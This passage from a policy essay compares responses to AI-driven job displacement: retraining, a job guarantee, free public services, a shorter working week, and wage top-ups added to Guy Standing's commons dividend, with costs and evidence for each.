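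Retraining is slow and its results vary. The best evidence is for short courses that train people for particular jobs local employers need to fill. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Lawrence Katz and others of trials in which such courses raised earnings by between 10 and 40 per cent. But the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, as a share of output, as the average rich country.

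Training for American workers who lost their jobs to trade raised their earnings, but the annual gain faded within a decade. Benjamin Hyman, who estimated the gain, suspects it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. AI could make this much worse. A claims handler who spends a year learning bookkeeping may finish just as AI systems become good at it. Older workers also tend to gain less from training, which is one reason Americans over 50 could choose wage insurance instead.

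Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend much of the automation tax on retraining, because a worker with a good new job no longer needs support and the tax can then fall. In their model, if displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. They see little evidence so far that displaced workers end up earning more.

### A guaranteed job

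A job guarantee offers a public job to anyone who wants one. In *Why a Basic Income Is Necessary for a Right to Work*, Standing (2012) rejected the idea as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that people can have a right to work only if they first have a right to a basic income, because following a boss's orders has little to do with freedom.

Standing returned to the job guarantee in openDemocracy's *Why a Job Guarantee is a bad joke for the precariat*, after several prominent Democratic senators had backed one. He expects most of the jobs to be menial and badly paid. He also fears a guarantee would drift into workfare, which makes people work for their benefits, because officials would have to decide what to do about anyone who turned a job down.

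Tcherneva (2012), in *The Job Guarantee*, replied that a basic income depends on the system it aims to undermine. If too many people used the payment to leave their jobs, for example, there would be less income to tax. This worry is reasonable today, but it doesn't apply under full automation, when machines produce the income.

The Australian economist Bill Mitchell, in *Work not UBI*, cites the Dutch government's scientific council, which asked why people who can and want to work should have to make do with an income instead of good work. Social Europe's *Five Reasons Why A Basic Income Won’t Solve Technological Unemployment* adds that a job guarantee maintains people's skills and spends money only on those who ask for a job.

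Some evidence suggests that the work itself matters. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which paid work improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of the workers would have carried on for a while without pay. In 2020, the public employment service began offering a job to everyone in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for more than a year. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that long-term unemployment there almost disappeared, and that participants gained security, social contact and a sense of purpose. Nobody had to accept a job, so the scheme avoided Standing's main objection, but it was very small.

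Dynan and colleagues also report a survey of 12,000 Americans, who were asked to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. For that future, 39 per cent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent preferred a basic income.

A job guarantee would do more for the courier than for the tax adviser. Thirty-five hours at the minimum wage would pay about £445 a week, which is more than twice his old wage but less than a third of hers. Employing 3.4 million people at that rate would cost about £79 billion a year, plus the cost of supervisors and equipment.

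Governments can create jobs quickly when they have to. The Civil Works Administration put about four million Americans to work within roughly two months in the winter of 1933–34, mostly on roads, schools and parks. Construction now needs more skill and machinery, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and old people instead. They expect many people to keep wanting human carers. Without that demand, jobs under full automation would exist mainly to benefit the workers.

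### Free services

Under universal basic services, the state provides essentials such as transport, internet access and housing for free. In 2017 a team at University College London estimated that a British package would cost £42 billion a year, or 2.3 per cent of output. The package included free bus travel, basic phone and internet access, meals for people who could not afford enough food, and rent-free social homes. The same money would have given everyone about £12 a week.

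Free services help some people much more than others. A courier who moved into a rent-free home would save £110 a week, nearly as much as Standing's top payment. The tax adviser has a car and a mortgage, so she would save little. But free services keep their value when prices rise, and landlords cannot absorb a free bus pass by charging higher rents.

In the United States, the most urgent service would be health care. Many Americans get their insurance from their employers, and the average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025. A family of four would get about $4,000 a year from the fund that Bernie Sanders proposes.

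Free buses could start within months, but building enough homes would take decades. Services would still be useful under full automation. AI could make teaching and medical advice much cheaper, but it could not do the same for land.

Standing wants public services alongside a basic income, but the two would compete for money. Scoop's *From Basic Income To Social Dividends* describes the economist Barbara Bergmann's proposal to build a well-funded, Swedish-style welfare state first and consider a basic income afterwards. The order matters less in Britain, which already has free health care, than in the United States.

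### A shorter working week

Shorter hours spread the loss of work instead of compensating the people who lose their jobs. If a tenth of paid work disappeared and everyone worked a tenth less, nobody would have to be unemployed. A median earner would lose £81 a week, or about £58 after tax.

OpenAI has proposed pilots of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026). In a study published in 2025, researchers followed nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that cut hours without cutting pay. Staff reported less burnout and more job satisfaction. But the organisations were trying to do the same work in less time, and an employer that succeeds in this has no reason to hire more people.

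Forcing employers to cut hours can even destroy jobs. When France shortened its legal working week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982, most workers kept their weekly pay, so each hour cost employers more. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2 to 4 per cent of the workers affected lost their jobs as a result.

Dynan and colleagues point out that sharing work helps only if displaced people can do the hours that others give up. A claims handler, for example, cannot cover a nurse's shifts. Earlier retirement has the same problem, but displaced workers could benefit from retiring themselves. Long-term unemployed Germans report much higher life satisfaction once they retire, while people who retire from a job report little change. The researchers who found this think it is because nobody expects retired people to work. This gives Standing some reason to hope that people would feel better living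 on a dividend they were entitled to than on unemployment benefit.

### What to add to Standing's plan

The largest gap in Standing's plan is between a full-time wage and the dividend. The government could fill some of it by topping up the £130 weekly dividend to 60 per cent of a displaced worker's old wage. A median earner would get another £356 a week. On the abrupt path, this would cost between 2.5 and 3 per cent of output on top of the dividend.

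The top-up would bring back the poverty trap. If the same worker took a job at £445 a week and lost the whole top-up, she would be only £89 better off before tax. She would keep 20 pence of each pound she earned, as the parcel packer did under means-tested benefits. Wage insurance would solve much of this problem by paying her half the difference between £810 and £445. She would then be about £270 better off and keep 61 pence of each pound.

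These policies conflict most with Standing's in the conditions they attach. Dynan and colleagues say that governments might make longer benefits depend on training or other steps towards a new job. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for people who have used up their unemployment benefit and for new workers who can prove they have searched for a job, with more money for those who take jobs in areas such as care. A government could attach conditions like these to the top-up while keeping the dividend unconditional. Someone who missed an appointment would then drop from £486 to £130 rather than to nothing. Even so, where there are no vacancies, making people search for jobs only creates more of what Standing calls work-for-labour.

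A job guarantee is compatible with a basic income if people can refuse the job. FitzRoy (2018) recommends combining the two, because a guarantee does not help unpaid carers and a basic income does not give anyone a good job. Councils would offer work at less than the minimum wage, and the basic income would make up the difference. This would be cheaper than a full-wage guarantee. But councils might then replace their existing cleaners and carers with people on the lower rate, which would add to the precariat.

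A shorter working week fits Standing's plan well. The smaller of his top pilot payments, worth about £65 now, would more than cover the £58 a median earner would lose by working a tenth less, provided the government didn't tax it back.

An automation tax fits less well with a commons fund. Standing's fund would collect more as the owners of AI earned more rent, while the tax would deliberately hold some automation back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also expect the tax to shrink as displaced workers find new jobs. That makes it a poor way to fund a permanent dividend but a good way to fund a temporary top-up, which would also be needed less as people went back to work.
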